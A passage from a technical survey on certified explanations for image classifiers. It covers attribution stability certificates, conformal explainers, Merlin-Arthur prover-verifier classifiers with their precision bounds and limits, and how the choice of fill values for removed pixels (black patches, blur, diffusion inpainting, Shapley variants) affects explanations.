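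They also find that mild smoothing can make predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. In their theorem, smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so with λ = 0.75, a bound of 0.80 becomes 0.85. An auditor who smooths the classifier is again testing a modified version of it.

### Certifying which pixels stay important

A different kind of certificate concerns the map itself. Anani and colleagues certify that a pixel stays among the most important when someone slightly changes the image. Their method treats both the classifier and the attribution method as black boxes:

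1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute an attribution map for each copy and mark its top K% of pixels.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it is in the top K% with probability above τ = 0.75, or as unimportant if it is outside with probability above τ. Otherwise, give no verdict.

The classifier doesn't change, but the certified map is a vote over noisy copies instead of the map that the attribution method gives for the original image. Moving the image by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise. In the worst case, this lowers a probability of τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The vote therefore keeps its majority as long as r is less than

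R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

Here r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The certificates have a confidence level of 99.9%, and their radius is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and are stored with 8 bits each, R = 0.10 allows about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image to change by one brightness step.

The team tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. When they computed the maps at the input layer of an 18-layer network, LRP and RISE had the most certified pixels, while the other backpropagation methods, including Integrated Gradients, had almost none. RISE covers the image with random masks and combines them according to the resulting class scores.

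At the network's final layer, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation were among the most stable methods because they produced almost the same grid-like pattern every time. Anani and colleagues also arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. These two methods scored close to chance. Deleting their certified pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because removing pixels in a grid-like pattern damages any image.

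Stability is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. A program that marks the same square in every picture produces a perfectly stable map without using the classifier. The stability of a prediction when we reveal more pixels can be just as trivial. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects the whole image is always stable because there are no pixels left to add. A stability certificate is useful only alongside evidence that the selected pixels are few and that the classifier relies on them.

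### Guarantees across images

The guarantees so far concern one image at a time. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) instead aim to keep the predicted class for a chosen share of images, such as 95%. Their method turns an existing attribution map into a region by keeping every pixel whose score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, they take a separate set of calibration images and find, for each one, the highest threshold at which the remaining pixels keep the predicted class when all the others take a baseline value. They then choose a common threshold low enough for about 95% of the calibration images.

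The theory comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks. If 99 calibration images and one new image come from the same distribution, the new image's threshold is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when there are no ties. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. This argument requires no assumptions about the classifier and no changes to it.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods with 50-layer networks on six datasets and report the best results for FastSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values. With super-pixels as the units, its 95% regions covered an average of 24% of the image on a dataset of ten kinds of animals but 95% on one of 102 kinds of flowers. KernelSHAP's regions covered about 95% of the image or more on every dataset, and regions that large explain very little even though they keep the prediction.

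The measured share of images that kept their class was often below the promised 95%. With single pixels as the units, it was 85% for FastSHAP on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 79% for GradientSHAP on pictures of dogs and cats. The test on dogs and cats used 9,312 images, so chance can't explain the shortfall. With super-pixels, the share was usually closer to 95%, but it was still only 90.5% for FastSHAP on a dataset of pets.

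The probable cause is that the theorem does not fully support the claim. The theorem limits the chance that a new image's own threshold is below the common one. When its own threshold is higher, the common threshold includes extra pixels, and Alkhatib and Lowry's proof assumes that these don't change the class. They wouldn't for a monotonic classifier, but the ladybug example shows that they can for others. One repair is to record, for each calibration image, the highest threshold such that the class stays the same at that threshold and every lower one. The rank argument would then guarantee the 95%, although the regions would be larger.

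Alkhatib and Lowry also describe their regions as sufficient "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features", but they test only one baseline, so even a corrected guarantee would hold only for that baseline. To check a single image, a user can choose its region first and then run the 738 queries on it.

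## Training a classifier whose explanations can be bounded

The guarantees so far apply to classifiers that are already trained. Developers can also design a classifier that bases its decision on its explanation. One network, the selector, picks a small part of each image, and a second network names the class from that part alone. High accuracy from the second network doesn't guarantee that the selected pixels are informative, because two networks that train together can learn to use uninformative pixels as a code. Wäldchen and colleagues designed the Merlin-Arthur classifier to prevent this by adding an adversary, and they proved a lower bound on the precision of the selected pixels. In this section, precision means the share of images containing the selected pixels that have the same true class as the original image.

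### A code made of sea and sky

In the earlier example of boat and island pictures, a patch of sea carried no information about the class. Suppose every picture contains both sea and sky, so a patch of sky is equally uninformative. A selector that sees the whole image can still pick sea for every boat and sky for every island. The classifier learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and it is always right. The information about the class comes from the selector's choice rather than the pixels, so a user who looks at the highlighted sea learns nothing about how to tell boats from islands.

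*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes selection as a cooperative game between the two networks and warns that nothing controls the information left outside the selection. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in methods that train one selector to explain any input quickly. When the selector and the predictor learn together, the explanations can encode the predictions. The paper's test for this, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that approximates the true class probabilities given any subset of the input, and its reliability depends on how good that approximation is. Such a predictor would give "boat" a probability of ½ for a patch of sea, which shows that the selector was using the patch as a code for "boat".

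Yu and colleagues proposed giving the unselected part of the input to an adversary that also tries to predict the class. If the selector picks the sea and leaves out the boat, the adversary can recognise the boat, and the selector's training penalises this. Wäldchen and colleagues found that a code can still work despite this adversary. Their counterexample uses film reviews, but three black-or-white pixels are enough to show the problem. Suppose the third pixel is always white, the first two are black or white with equal probability, and the class is "object" when the first two match. The selector keeps only the first pixel if the second is black, and keeps the first and third if the second is white.

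The classifier can infer the second pixel from whether it received the third, so it is always right. The adversary sees the second pixel but never the first, and can only guess. Yet every selected feature occurs equally often in both classes, so its precision is 0.5.

### Arthur, Merlin and Morgana

In complexity theory, a Merlin-Arthur protocol has a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin, who tries to convince a verifier, Arthur, that a statement is true. The classifier borrows these names for its programs and adds a third:

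- Arthur, the verifier, receives part of an image and either names a class or answers "don't know".
- Merlin, the helpful prover, selects pixels that lead Arthur to the right class.
- Morgana, the adversarial prover, selects pixels from the same image that lead Arthur to a wrong class.

Neither prover can alter a pixel, and Arthur is not told which prover selected the pixels he sees. Under these rules, Morgana can break the sea-and-sky code by selecting the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur can avoid this error only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin cannot use them either. Merlin therefore has to select a feature that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as a hull or a palm tree. Morgana also breaks the three-pixel code, by including the third pixel exactly when Merlin would leave it out.

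Arthur needs the "don't know" answer. Without it, Arthur would have to name a class even for a patch of sky, and Morgana could use that patch to mislead Arthur about any picture of the other class that contains it.

Prover completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class when shown Morgana's pixels. Both matter, because an Arthur that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness but a prover completeness of zero.

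Shiyu Chang and colleagues proposed the three-player game in 2019, before the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Their paper, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, showed that the provers' best strategy is to select features that have high mutual information with the class. The proof assumed that features are independent, that provers choose each feature without seeing its surroundings, and that all players play optimally. None of these assumptions is realistic for photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues dropped them and derived a bound that depends on how well the players perform.

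### The losses and the training loop

Each prover may select at most k pixels, and the program sets the others to a baseline or a random value. Arthur returns a probability for each class and for "don't know". Let c be the true class. The three losses are

Merlin's loss = −log P(c), given Merlin's pixels,

Morgana's loss = −log [P(c) + P(don't know)], given Morgana's pixels,

Arthur's loss = (1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss.

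Merlin tries to lower the first loss and Morgana tries to raise the second, while Arthur tries to lower their weighted sum. Suppose Arthur sees Morgana's pixels and assigns 0.1 to the right class, 0.7 to "don't know" and 0.2 to a wrong class. The second loss is then −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If Morgana finds pixels that raise the wrong class to 0.9, the loss becomes −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. The weight γ sets how much soundness counts, and the team kept it above ½.

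Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train Arthur on complete images in the usual way.
2. Let Merlin and Morgana each select pixels from the training images.
3. Adjust Arthur's weights to lower its loss on both selections.
4. If the provers are neural networks, adjust Merlin's weights to lower the first loss and Morgana's to raise the second.
5. Train Arthur on complete images again, then return to step 2.

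Each prover can be either a U-Net, which outputs a value for every pixel, or an optimiser that runs a new search on each image. An optimiser needs more computation per image but can exploit a new weakness in Arthur immediately, whereas a U-Net has to learn to exploit it. A U-Net's training can also diverge while Arthur is hard to fool.

This three-way contest may never converge, but the guarantee doesn't require it to, because the team measures prover completeness and soundness on test images after training, just as developers measure accuracy. They can use any version from the training run that performs well. The method also gets around the hardness of finding small sufficient subsets this way, by searching without a guarantee and then checking the result.

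An optimiser playing Merlin needs the true label to compute its loss. For a new image without a label, a user could search once for each class and see which search convinces Arthur. If Arthur fails with Merlin on at most 5% of the images in each class and with Morgana on at most 2%, then for at least 93% of images the search for the right class succeeds and the search for the wrong class fails.

### A theorem for a perfect adversary

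The first theorem assumes a fixed Merlin, the best possible Arthur for that Merlin, and a perfect Morgana, which finds a misleading feature whenever one exists. Arthur fails on an image if it doesn't pick the right class from Merlin's pixels or if it picks the wrong class from Morgana's. If this Arthur fails on a share ε of images, then there is a set D′, containing at least a share 1 − ε of all images, on which Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1.

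The proof uses D′, the set of images on which Arthur does not fail. Suppose Merlin selects a feature from a boat picture in D′, and the same feature also occurs in an island picture in D′. Arthur answers "boat" to this feature, since it does not fail on the boat picture. Morgana could therefore fool Arthur by selecting the feature from the island picture, which contradicts the island picture being in D′. So no feature that Merlin selects from an image in D′ can occur in both classes within D′.

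A perfect Morgana has to be able to try every permitted selection. That is practical for a table with 14 columns, which has 3,432 possible selections of seven columns, but not for a 28 × 28 image, which has about 2 × 10²² possible selections of ten pixels.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers D′ instead of the whole dataset. Leaving out a few images can turn useless features into perfect ones, as an invented dataset by Wäldchen and colleagues shows:

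| | Six images with one item each | One crowded image |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | a different fish in each | all six fruits |
| Class B | a different fruit in each | all six fish |

Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur can answer accordingly. This works on all but the two crowded images out of 14, so ε is 1/7 and D′ consists of the other 12. Within D′, any fish shows that the image belongs to class A. But in the whole dataset, each particular fish occurs in one image of class A and one of class B, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries 0 bits of information about the class.

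Morgana can't prevent this, because it can fool Arthur only on the crowded images. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, prover completeness and soundness both rise to 99%, but the precision is still 0.5.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The dataset deceives because the fish are spread over many images of class A but packed into one image of class B. Asymmetric feature correlation (AFC), written κ, measures this imbalance. For a class, a set F of features and one feature z in F, let

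κ(z, F) = P(z in image | other class, image contains a feature from F) / P(z in image | this class, image contains a feature from F).

If the class is A and F is the six fish, the ratio for each fish is 1 ÷ ⅙ = 6, because each fish occurs in the only class B image that contains fish, but in just one of the six class A images that do. For any class and set F, we can find the largest ratio among the features in each of the class's images that contain a feature from F, and average these ratios. The dataset's κ is the largest such average over all choices of class and F. The fish-and-fruit dataset has κ = 6, and the version with 99 of each has κ = 99.

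### The bound for imperfect players

The second theorem covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to make mistakes. The average precision Pr of Merlin's features satisfies

Pr ≥ 1 − εc − (κ/α)εs / (1 − εc + (κ/α)εs/B).

The symbols have these meanings:

- εc is the share of images on which Arthur doesn't name the right class from Merlin's pixels, taken from the class where this share is larger. Prover completeness is at least 1 − εc in both classes.
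- εs is the share of images on which Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's pixels, again for the worse class. Soundness is at least 1 − εs.
- B is the frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
- κ is the AFC of the dataset.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. Among images that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of a class, it divides Morgana's success rate on images of the other class by Merlin's on images of the right one, and takes the lower result of the two classes.

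When the classes are equally common and κ = α = 1, the bound follows from looking at all the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur that an image shows a boat. At least 1 − εc of the boat images contain such a feature. At most εs of the island images do, since Morgana could otherwise fool Arthur more often. An image that contains one of these features is therefore an island with probability at most εs / (1 − εc + εs). The separate term εc allows for images on which Merlin fails, where the selected pixels may have a precision of 0. The factor κ extends the result from the whole set of features to single features, and dividing by α corrects for features that Morgana overlooks.

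For εc = 0.05, εs = 0.02 and B = 1, the results are as follows:

| κ/α | Precision is at least | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.272 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The third column uses the conversion from the first section, 1 − H_b(Pr). It requires a precision bound above 0.5, the precision of uninformative features when classes are balanced. In this example, the bound falls below 0.5 once κ/α exceeds about 39.

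The table depends heavily on κ and α, which cannot be determined from the measured error rates. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, εc and εs are both 0.01. Someone who assumed κ/α = 1 would calculate a precision of at least 0.98, but the actual precision is 0.5. With the correct value, κ = 99, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.49. The bound is nearly exact here, so a better proof could not remove the need for κ.

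Sampling error weakens the result further. With 1,000 test images in each class, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.047 to both error rates at 95% confidence. The first precision in the table then falls from 0.929 to 0.834, and the second from 0.776 to 0.478. These figures assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will be used on.

### Limits on κ and α

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that κ cannot exceed the largest number of features in any one image. If Merlin may select only a 5 × 5 patch of a 28 × 28 digit, there are 576 possible positions, so κ is at most 576. That limit is still too large to give a useful guarantee at the error rates in the table. With εc = 0.05 and α = 1, a precision of 0.9 is guaranteed only if Morgana fools Arthur on fewer than one image in 11,000. If Merlin may select any set of pixels, the limit on κ is 2⁷⁸⁴, which is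 far too large to be useful.

The other unknown, α, depends on whether Morgana's task is as easy as Merlin's. It can be harder even if both use the same program. Suppose each class A image has exactly ten non-black pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. For each class A image, there is a class B image that has the same ten pixels among hundreds of non-black ones. Merlin selects all ten non-black pixels from a class A image, and any 11 from a class B image. Arthur answers "A" to ten pixels with the right total, "B" to 11 pixels, and "don't know" to anything else.

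Arthur is always right with Merlin's help, although the ten pixels also occur in a class B image. To exploit this, Morgana has to find ten pixels with the right total among hundreds. This is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so α could be close to 0. The team expects the surroundings of a feature to make much less difference in most real data.

For an auditor, α depends mostly on resources. The auditor can test a company's Arthur with an independent Morgana, but the measured soundness is of little use if the company's Merlin searches far more effectively than Morgana. If Morgana finds a misleading feature in only one in ten of the images that contain one, while Merlin always succeeds, α is 0.1. A measured error of 2% then has the same effect on the bound as an error of 20% against a perfect Morgana.

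### How hard it is to exploit the loophole

A dataset may have a large κ without Merlin and Arthur ever finding the features responsible. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, considers a dishonest Merlin and Arthur who search for these features on purpose, aiming for the lowest possible precision while keeping prover completeness and soundness above set levels. He proves that this problem is NP-hard by showing that any method for solving it could also find the densest part of a network.

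The proof starts from any graph. Each point becomes an image outside the class, and each line between points becomes two images inside it. Merlin can choose between two features for each line. The honest feature occurs only in the line's two in-class images, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the two out-of-class images at the ends of the line, so its precision is ½. The soundness requirement lets Arthur misclassify at most k out-of-class images. To use as many deceptive features as possible, Merlin has to find the k points with the most lines between them.

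For example, suppose points A, B and C are all connected to one another, D is connected only to C, and k is 3. Choosing A, B and C allows three deceptive features and an average precision of 0.625. Choosing B, C and D allows two, with an average precision of 0.75. Four points can be checked by hand, but no known algorithm quickly finds the best choice in every large graph.

Approximating the best deception is also hard. Under a further conjecture about dense subgraphs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss of precision within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the largest possible, where m is the number of available features. This gives little protection, because the factor is less than 6 for a million features, ignoring constants. The theorem would not rule out an algorithm that always achieves a sixth of the largest possible loss.

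Wäldchen warns that the results do not yet rule out deception, because they concern only the worst case. Ordinary classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks learn to classify real images. Particular cases can be easy, as in the fish-and-fruit dataset, where anyone who looks can see the code. A more practical obstacle to deception is that a code learned from training images must also work on test images, which rules out codes based on accidental patterns in the training set. The results and this obstacle make accidental exploitation less likely, but they do not give an auditor a value of κ for the bound.

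### Tests on digits and census data

To compare the bound with actual precision, Wäldchen and colleagues needed a dataset in which small features recur. They used handwritten digits, with one classifier to tell 2s from 4s and another to tell 6s from 9s. For each feature that Merlin selected, they searched the dataset for other images containing it and counted how many belonged to the same class. One feature from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

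Calculating the bound required assuming that κ and α were of moderate size. The calculated bound was never above the measured average precision, which supports the assumption for these digits. It was close to the measured value when Merlin could select many pixels but fell sharply for very small selections. One reason is that Arthur then tended to stop identifying one of the two classes, and the bound uses the results for the worse class. The bound was also pessimistic when Merlin was a U-Net and Morgana an optimiser, since Merlin had to learn from the training images while Morgana could search each test image directly.

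The measured precision is uncertain, since a feature with a true precision of 0.8 would produce 13 matches out of 13 about one time in 18. Averaging over many features reduces this uncertainty, but the test covers only two pairs of digits, and the team calls for tests on more datasets.

Another experiment, on five digits, measured how much Merlin and Arthur rely on a code. It compared two amounts of uncertainty about the class. The first is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only that an image contains the feature. The second is the most that Arthur's error rate allows for someone who also knows that Merlin chose the feature. The first minus the second is a lower bound on the information that Merlin's choice conveys. In the sea-and-sky example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the code conveys 1 bit.

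Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin could select very few pixels and the selected pixels became uninformative. With Morgana and soundness above 95%, the measured use of a code fell to zero. Arthur made more errors on the smallest selections, as expected when a few pixels aren't enough to identify a digit.

The team also trained a classifier on census data to discriminate by sex while penalising Merlin for revealing it. When they required high soundness, either Merlin revealed the feature anyway or Arthur's accuracy fell to about chance, as the theory predicts.

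### From pixels to concepts

Digits are much simpler than photographs, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pixel version does poorly on large image datasets. The paper, which shares two authors with the original work, therefore moves the game from pixels to concepts. CLIP, a pretrained network, scores how well a photograph matches each of about 10,000 words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the image from the selected scores alone.

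The table gives prover completeness for the first two rows and ordinary accuracy for the others. COCOLogic is a set of real photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-Arthur classifier on pixels | 35.06% | 15.27% | 42.57% |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 67.04% | 83.32% | 75.42% |
| Linear concept model, no game | 68.59% | 75.42% | 58.84% |
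| Nonlinear concept model, no game | 69.02% | 79.29% | 70.09% |
| ResNet-50 on complete images | 76.01% | 81.45% | 65.80% |

Using concepts instead of pixels made the game workable on ImageNet, but most of the gain probably comes from CLIP, since concept models without the game scored slightly higher. The pixel version also used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and could select only 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in each image. On CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, the Neural Concept Verifier beat every other model in the table, but the concept models without the game used a sparser version of the CLIP scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game.

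Soundness on ImageNet was 99.94% for the concept version and 99.65% for the pixel version. The pixel version's Arthur was rarely fooled but named the right class for only about a third of the images, so soundness needs to be read alongside prover completeness. Both figures measure resistance only to the Morgana that the team trained, and a stronger one might fool Arthur more often.

The explanations are easier to read than scattered pixels. On synthetic scenes, the selected concepts recovered the rule for one class, a small cube and a small metal sphere. But the guarantee takes the concept scores as given. CLIP computes them from the whole image, so a high score for "mug" may depend on the table under the mug, and the game would not reveal this.

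The game does not remove shortcuts either, because a shortcut helps predict the class in the data that contains it. When every training image in one synthetic dataset had the shortcut, the Neural Concept Verifier reached 94.2% on images without it, compared with 95.0% for the nonlinear concept model. When 5% of the training images lacked the shortcut, the Neural Concept Verifier reached 98.9% and the nonlinear concept model 96.1%.

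### No computed bound for ImageNet

Turan and colleagues never calculate the precision bound for their classifier. They state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as a "theoretical lens" instead of a certificate. Precision itself also cannot be meaningfully measured for CLIP scores. The scores are continuous, so almost no two images share the same 32 values. In a finite dataset, each feature then occurs only in the image it came from, and counting matches would give a precision of 1 whether or not the feature is informative.

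Having many classes causes another problem. The theorems cover two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply them to each class against all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class is only 0.011 bits, because guessing "no" is right 99.9% of the time. The mutual-information bound is therefore positive only if the guaranteed precision exceeds 0.999. The guaranteed precision can't exceed 1 − εc, so a class with a prover completeness of 67% gets no guarantee from this theorem, even with perfect soundness and κ = α = 1. A proof designed for many classes might give a stronger guarantee.

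### What the certificate covers

The bound in the second theorem holds for any type of model, whether Arthur is a convolutional network, a transformer or a lookup table. It also doesn't require a fill-in distribution, which sampling bounds use to model what the hidden pixels might have contained. It instead requires limits on κ, a property of the data, and α, which compares the two provers.

The theorem does not certify an existing classifier, because it concerns answers to partial images and an ordinary network has learned only from complete ones. Someone could use such a network as Arthur by treating low confidence as "don't know", and the inequality would still hold. But Morgana would probably fool it easily, because it has never learned to withhold an answer. Even a good result would describe only how the network responds to Merlin's selections, while users would rely on its response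 to the complete image.

A company that wants the guarantee therefore has to replace its classifier with a trained Arthur and Merlin. On ImageNet, moving from ResNet-50 to the Neural Concept Verifier would lower accuracy by nine percentage points, and the company would still need a limit on κ and α before it could state a bound.

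## What to put in place of removed pixels

A convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it, so anyone who explains an existing network by hiding pixels, instead of training a Merlin-Arthur classifier, has to choose values to replace them. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and the sampling bounds all depend on these values. In this section, precision again means the probability that the predicted class stays the same.

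### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues tested the most common choice, black, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. For a picture of a flatworm, the predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", labels that fit the grid of black squares better than the worm. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. The team calls this effect missingness bias.

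The bias carries over to explanations. The team ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would. They also blacked out patches in the order given by four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from the same architecture trained with another random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. Predictions changed at roughly the same rate for all four, so the test couldn't show whether LIME had found patches that mattered to the network.

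Filling the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It also leaves information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in images they had blurred completely.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Occlusion would treat those parts as evidence for a tumour, because covering them lowers the tumour score.

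### How the baseline changes Integrated Gradients

The baseline in Integrated Gradients also represents missing information, although the method doesn't remove any pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared several baselines on an ImageNet network. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out its black parts, the same fault as with the blackbird.

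A strip of seven pixels shows how much the baseline matters. Three white pixels (value 1) form a bar in the middle, with two black pixels (value 0) on each side, and the classifier's score is the sum of the seven values. Integrated Gradients then gives each pixel an attribution equal to its value minus its baseline value. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting pixels beyond the ends as black.

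| Baseline | Outermost black pixels | Black pixels beside the bar | White pixels at the bar's edges | White pixel in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| Blurred image | 0 | −⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |

The classifier treats all seven pixels alike, but with the blurred baseline the map marks only the edges of the bar. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that blurring favours fine detail because it hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. They also tried a baseline that sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its own. No pixel then matches its baseline value, but the baseline is close to a negative of the picture, so it contains a lot of information about it.

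Another option, expected gradients, averages the maps over many baselines drawn from the training images. This avoids overlooking pixels of any one colour but needs more samples to converge, and the user still has to choose a distribution. On 1,000 images, the team removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the class score fell. Baselines from training images and from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, the same pattern as in Han and colleagues' tests. The team doesn't name a best baseline.

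### An invented cat and a hidden reliance on water

In an appendix to their work on Merlin-Arthur classifiers, Wäldchen and colleagues describe two opposite errors. In the first, a cat-shaped set of pixels is selected from an entirely black image, and the rest is filled with random noise. A classifier can then recognise a black cat on a noisy background, although the cat comes only from the outline of the selection. In real pictures, a black area usually continues into more black, so a realistic fill would make the outline disappear.

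An optimiser searching for a small set of pixels that preserves the class can produce this trick by accident. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) reproduces a picture of a bird for which several optimisers produced masks shaped like a new bird's head. A sampling bound does not prevent this, because if the classifier outputs "bird" for nearly every noise fill, 738 queries will correctly certify a high precision for that kind of noise.

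The second error comes from a fill that is too realistic. Suppose a faulty classifier labels any picture containing water "ship". A user keeps only the ship and uses an inpainter, a generative model that completes pictures, to fill in the rest. Ships in the inpainter's training data are nearly always on water, so it paints the water back. The classifier then outputs "ship" because of the water, but the ship appears to be the reason. An inpainter trained on the horse photographs could restore the source tag in the same way.

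Suppose the inpainter adds water in 99% of its samples. The ship's pixels then have a precision of 0.99, although the classifier ignores them. If we instead fill the background from randomly chosen photographs, and one in ten of these fills contains water, the precision is 0.10. However, pasting in other photographs leaves visible seams and can add a second object.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

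Users of Shapley values also disagree about how to fill in hidden features. Conditional values (the observational values of the first section) fill them in as an ideal inpainter would, while interventional values fill them in without regard to the visible features. Alkhatib and Lowry note that the interventional approach can produce unrealistic combinations.

Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains a ship and x₂ be 1 if it contains water. Suppose that in the data the two always occur together, in half of the pictures. These are the Shapley values of three classifiers for a picture with both:

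| Classifier | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) |
| x₂ | (¼, ¼) | (0, ½) |
| 4x₁ − 3x₂ | (¼, ¼) | (2, −1½) |

All three classifiers output 1 when both features are present and 0 when neither is, so they agree on every picture in the data. Conditional values use only those outputs, so they are the same for all three classifiers. Interventional values also use the outputs for a ship without water and water without a ship.

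The case for conditional values is that training never determined the classifier's outputs on unrealistic pictures. The third classifier gives 4 for a ship without water, and if no such picture ever occurs, it is hard to see why that number should affect an explanation. A dishonest developer can also use these outputs to hide a classifier's biases from LIME and SHAP. Wäldchen and colleagues cite demonstrations in which the classifier behaves normally on real inputs and differently on the unrealistic ones that both methods generate. The Connect Four paper mentions a possible defence, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, which uses conditional values.

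An engineer wants to know whether the classifier recognises ships or water, because someone will eventually submit a photograph of a ship in dry dock. Conditional values cannot answer that question even with perfect knowledge of the data, so interventional values seem the right choice for finding shortcuts. The altered pictures should still be ones that could plausibly occur, such as a ship in dry dock rather than a ship surrounded by coloured noise.

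### Why a dataset does not supply the right fill

Using conditional values requires knowing how the hidden pixels vary given the visible ones. One way to estimate this is to collect all the images that contain the selected pixels and look at what surrounds them. This worked for small pieces of handwritten digits, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that in more complex data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably not occur twice.

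Suppose a patch has 20 independent details, each present in half of all images. The probability that another image matches all 20 is about one in a million, so a dataset of a million images should contain about one other match. A patch that shows a dog's muzzle has far more detail than that. The user could accept approximate matches, but would then have to decide which differences don't matter, and the classifier may be sensitive to those differences.

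A generative model makes such decisions implicitly, and Wäldchen and colleagues knew of no method that bounds how good these models are. Suppose the probabilities that the model and the true distribution assign to any event differ by at most t. "The class stays the same" is one such event, so the precision measured with the model is within t of the true precision. If 738 queries show a precision of at least 0.885 with inpainted backgrounds, and t is 0.1, the true precision is at least 0.785. But estimating t for one selection of pixels requires many real images that contain it, which the dataset doesn't have.

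### Tests with diffusion inpainting

Recent work fills in the removed pixels with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that an attribution map ranks highest, with the name of the class that the classifier ranked second as the prompt. The map scores well if the prediction changes to that class, rather than to something unrelated such as "jigsaw puzzle".

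The paper then compared how well different fills separate real attribution maps from random ones. It rescaled each test's results to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average real method and a random map:

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

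Inpainting did best on all three convolutional networks, but no better than blur on a vision transformer. The choice of fill also changed the ranking of methods. On convolutional networks, the older fills put SmoothGrad first, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. The paper suggests that deleting or blurring SmoothGrad's scattered pixels produces especially unnatural images.

These results are good evidence that inpainting reduces missingness bias, but they don't address the hidden reliance on water. Prompting the inpainter for the second-choice class also differs from sampling what might really have been there. The inpainter may add a new object if the region is large enough, so the paper never repaints more than half of the image. It also had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion draws poorly, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50. In a survey, 22 people mostly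 preferred the maps that inpainting ranked highest, but their preferences can't show which pixels a network uses.

Inpainting is easier to defend when the user specifies the change. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with healthy tissue. If the rest of the scan stays the same, any change in the prediction is due to replacing the lesion.

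### Connect Four, where information can simply be missing

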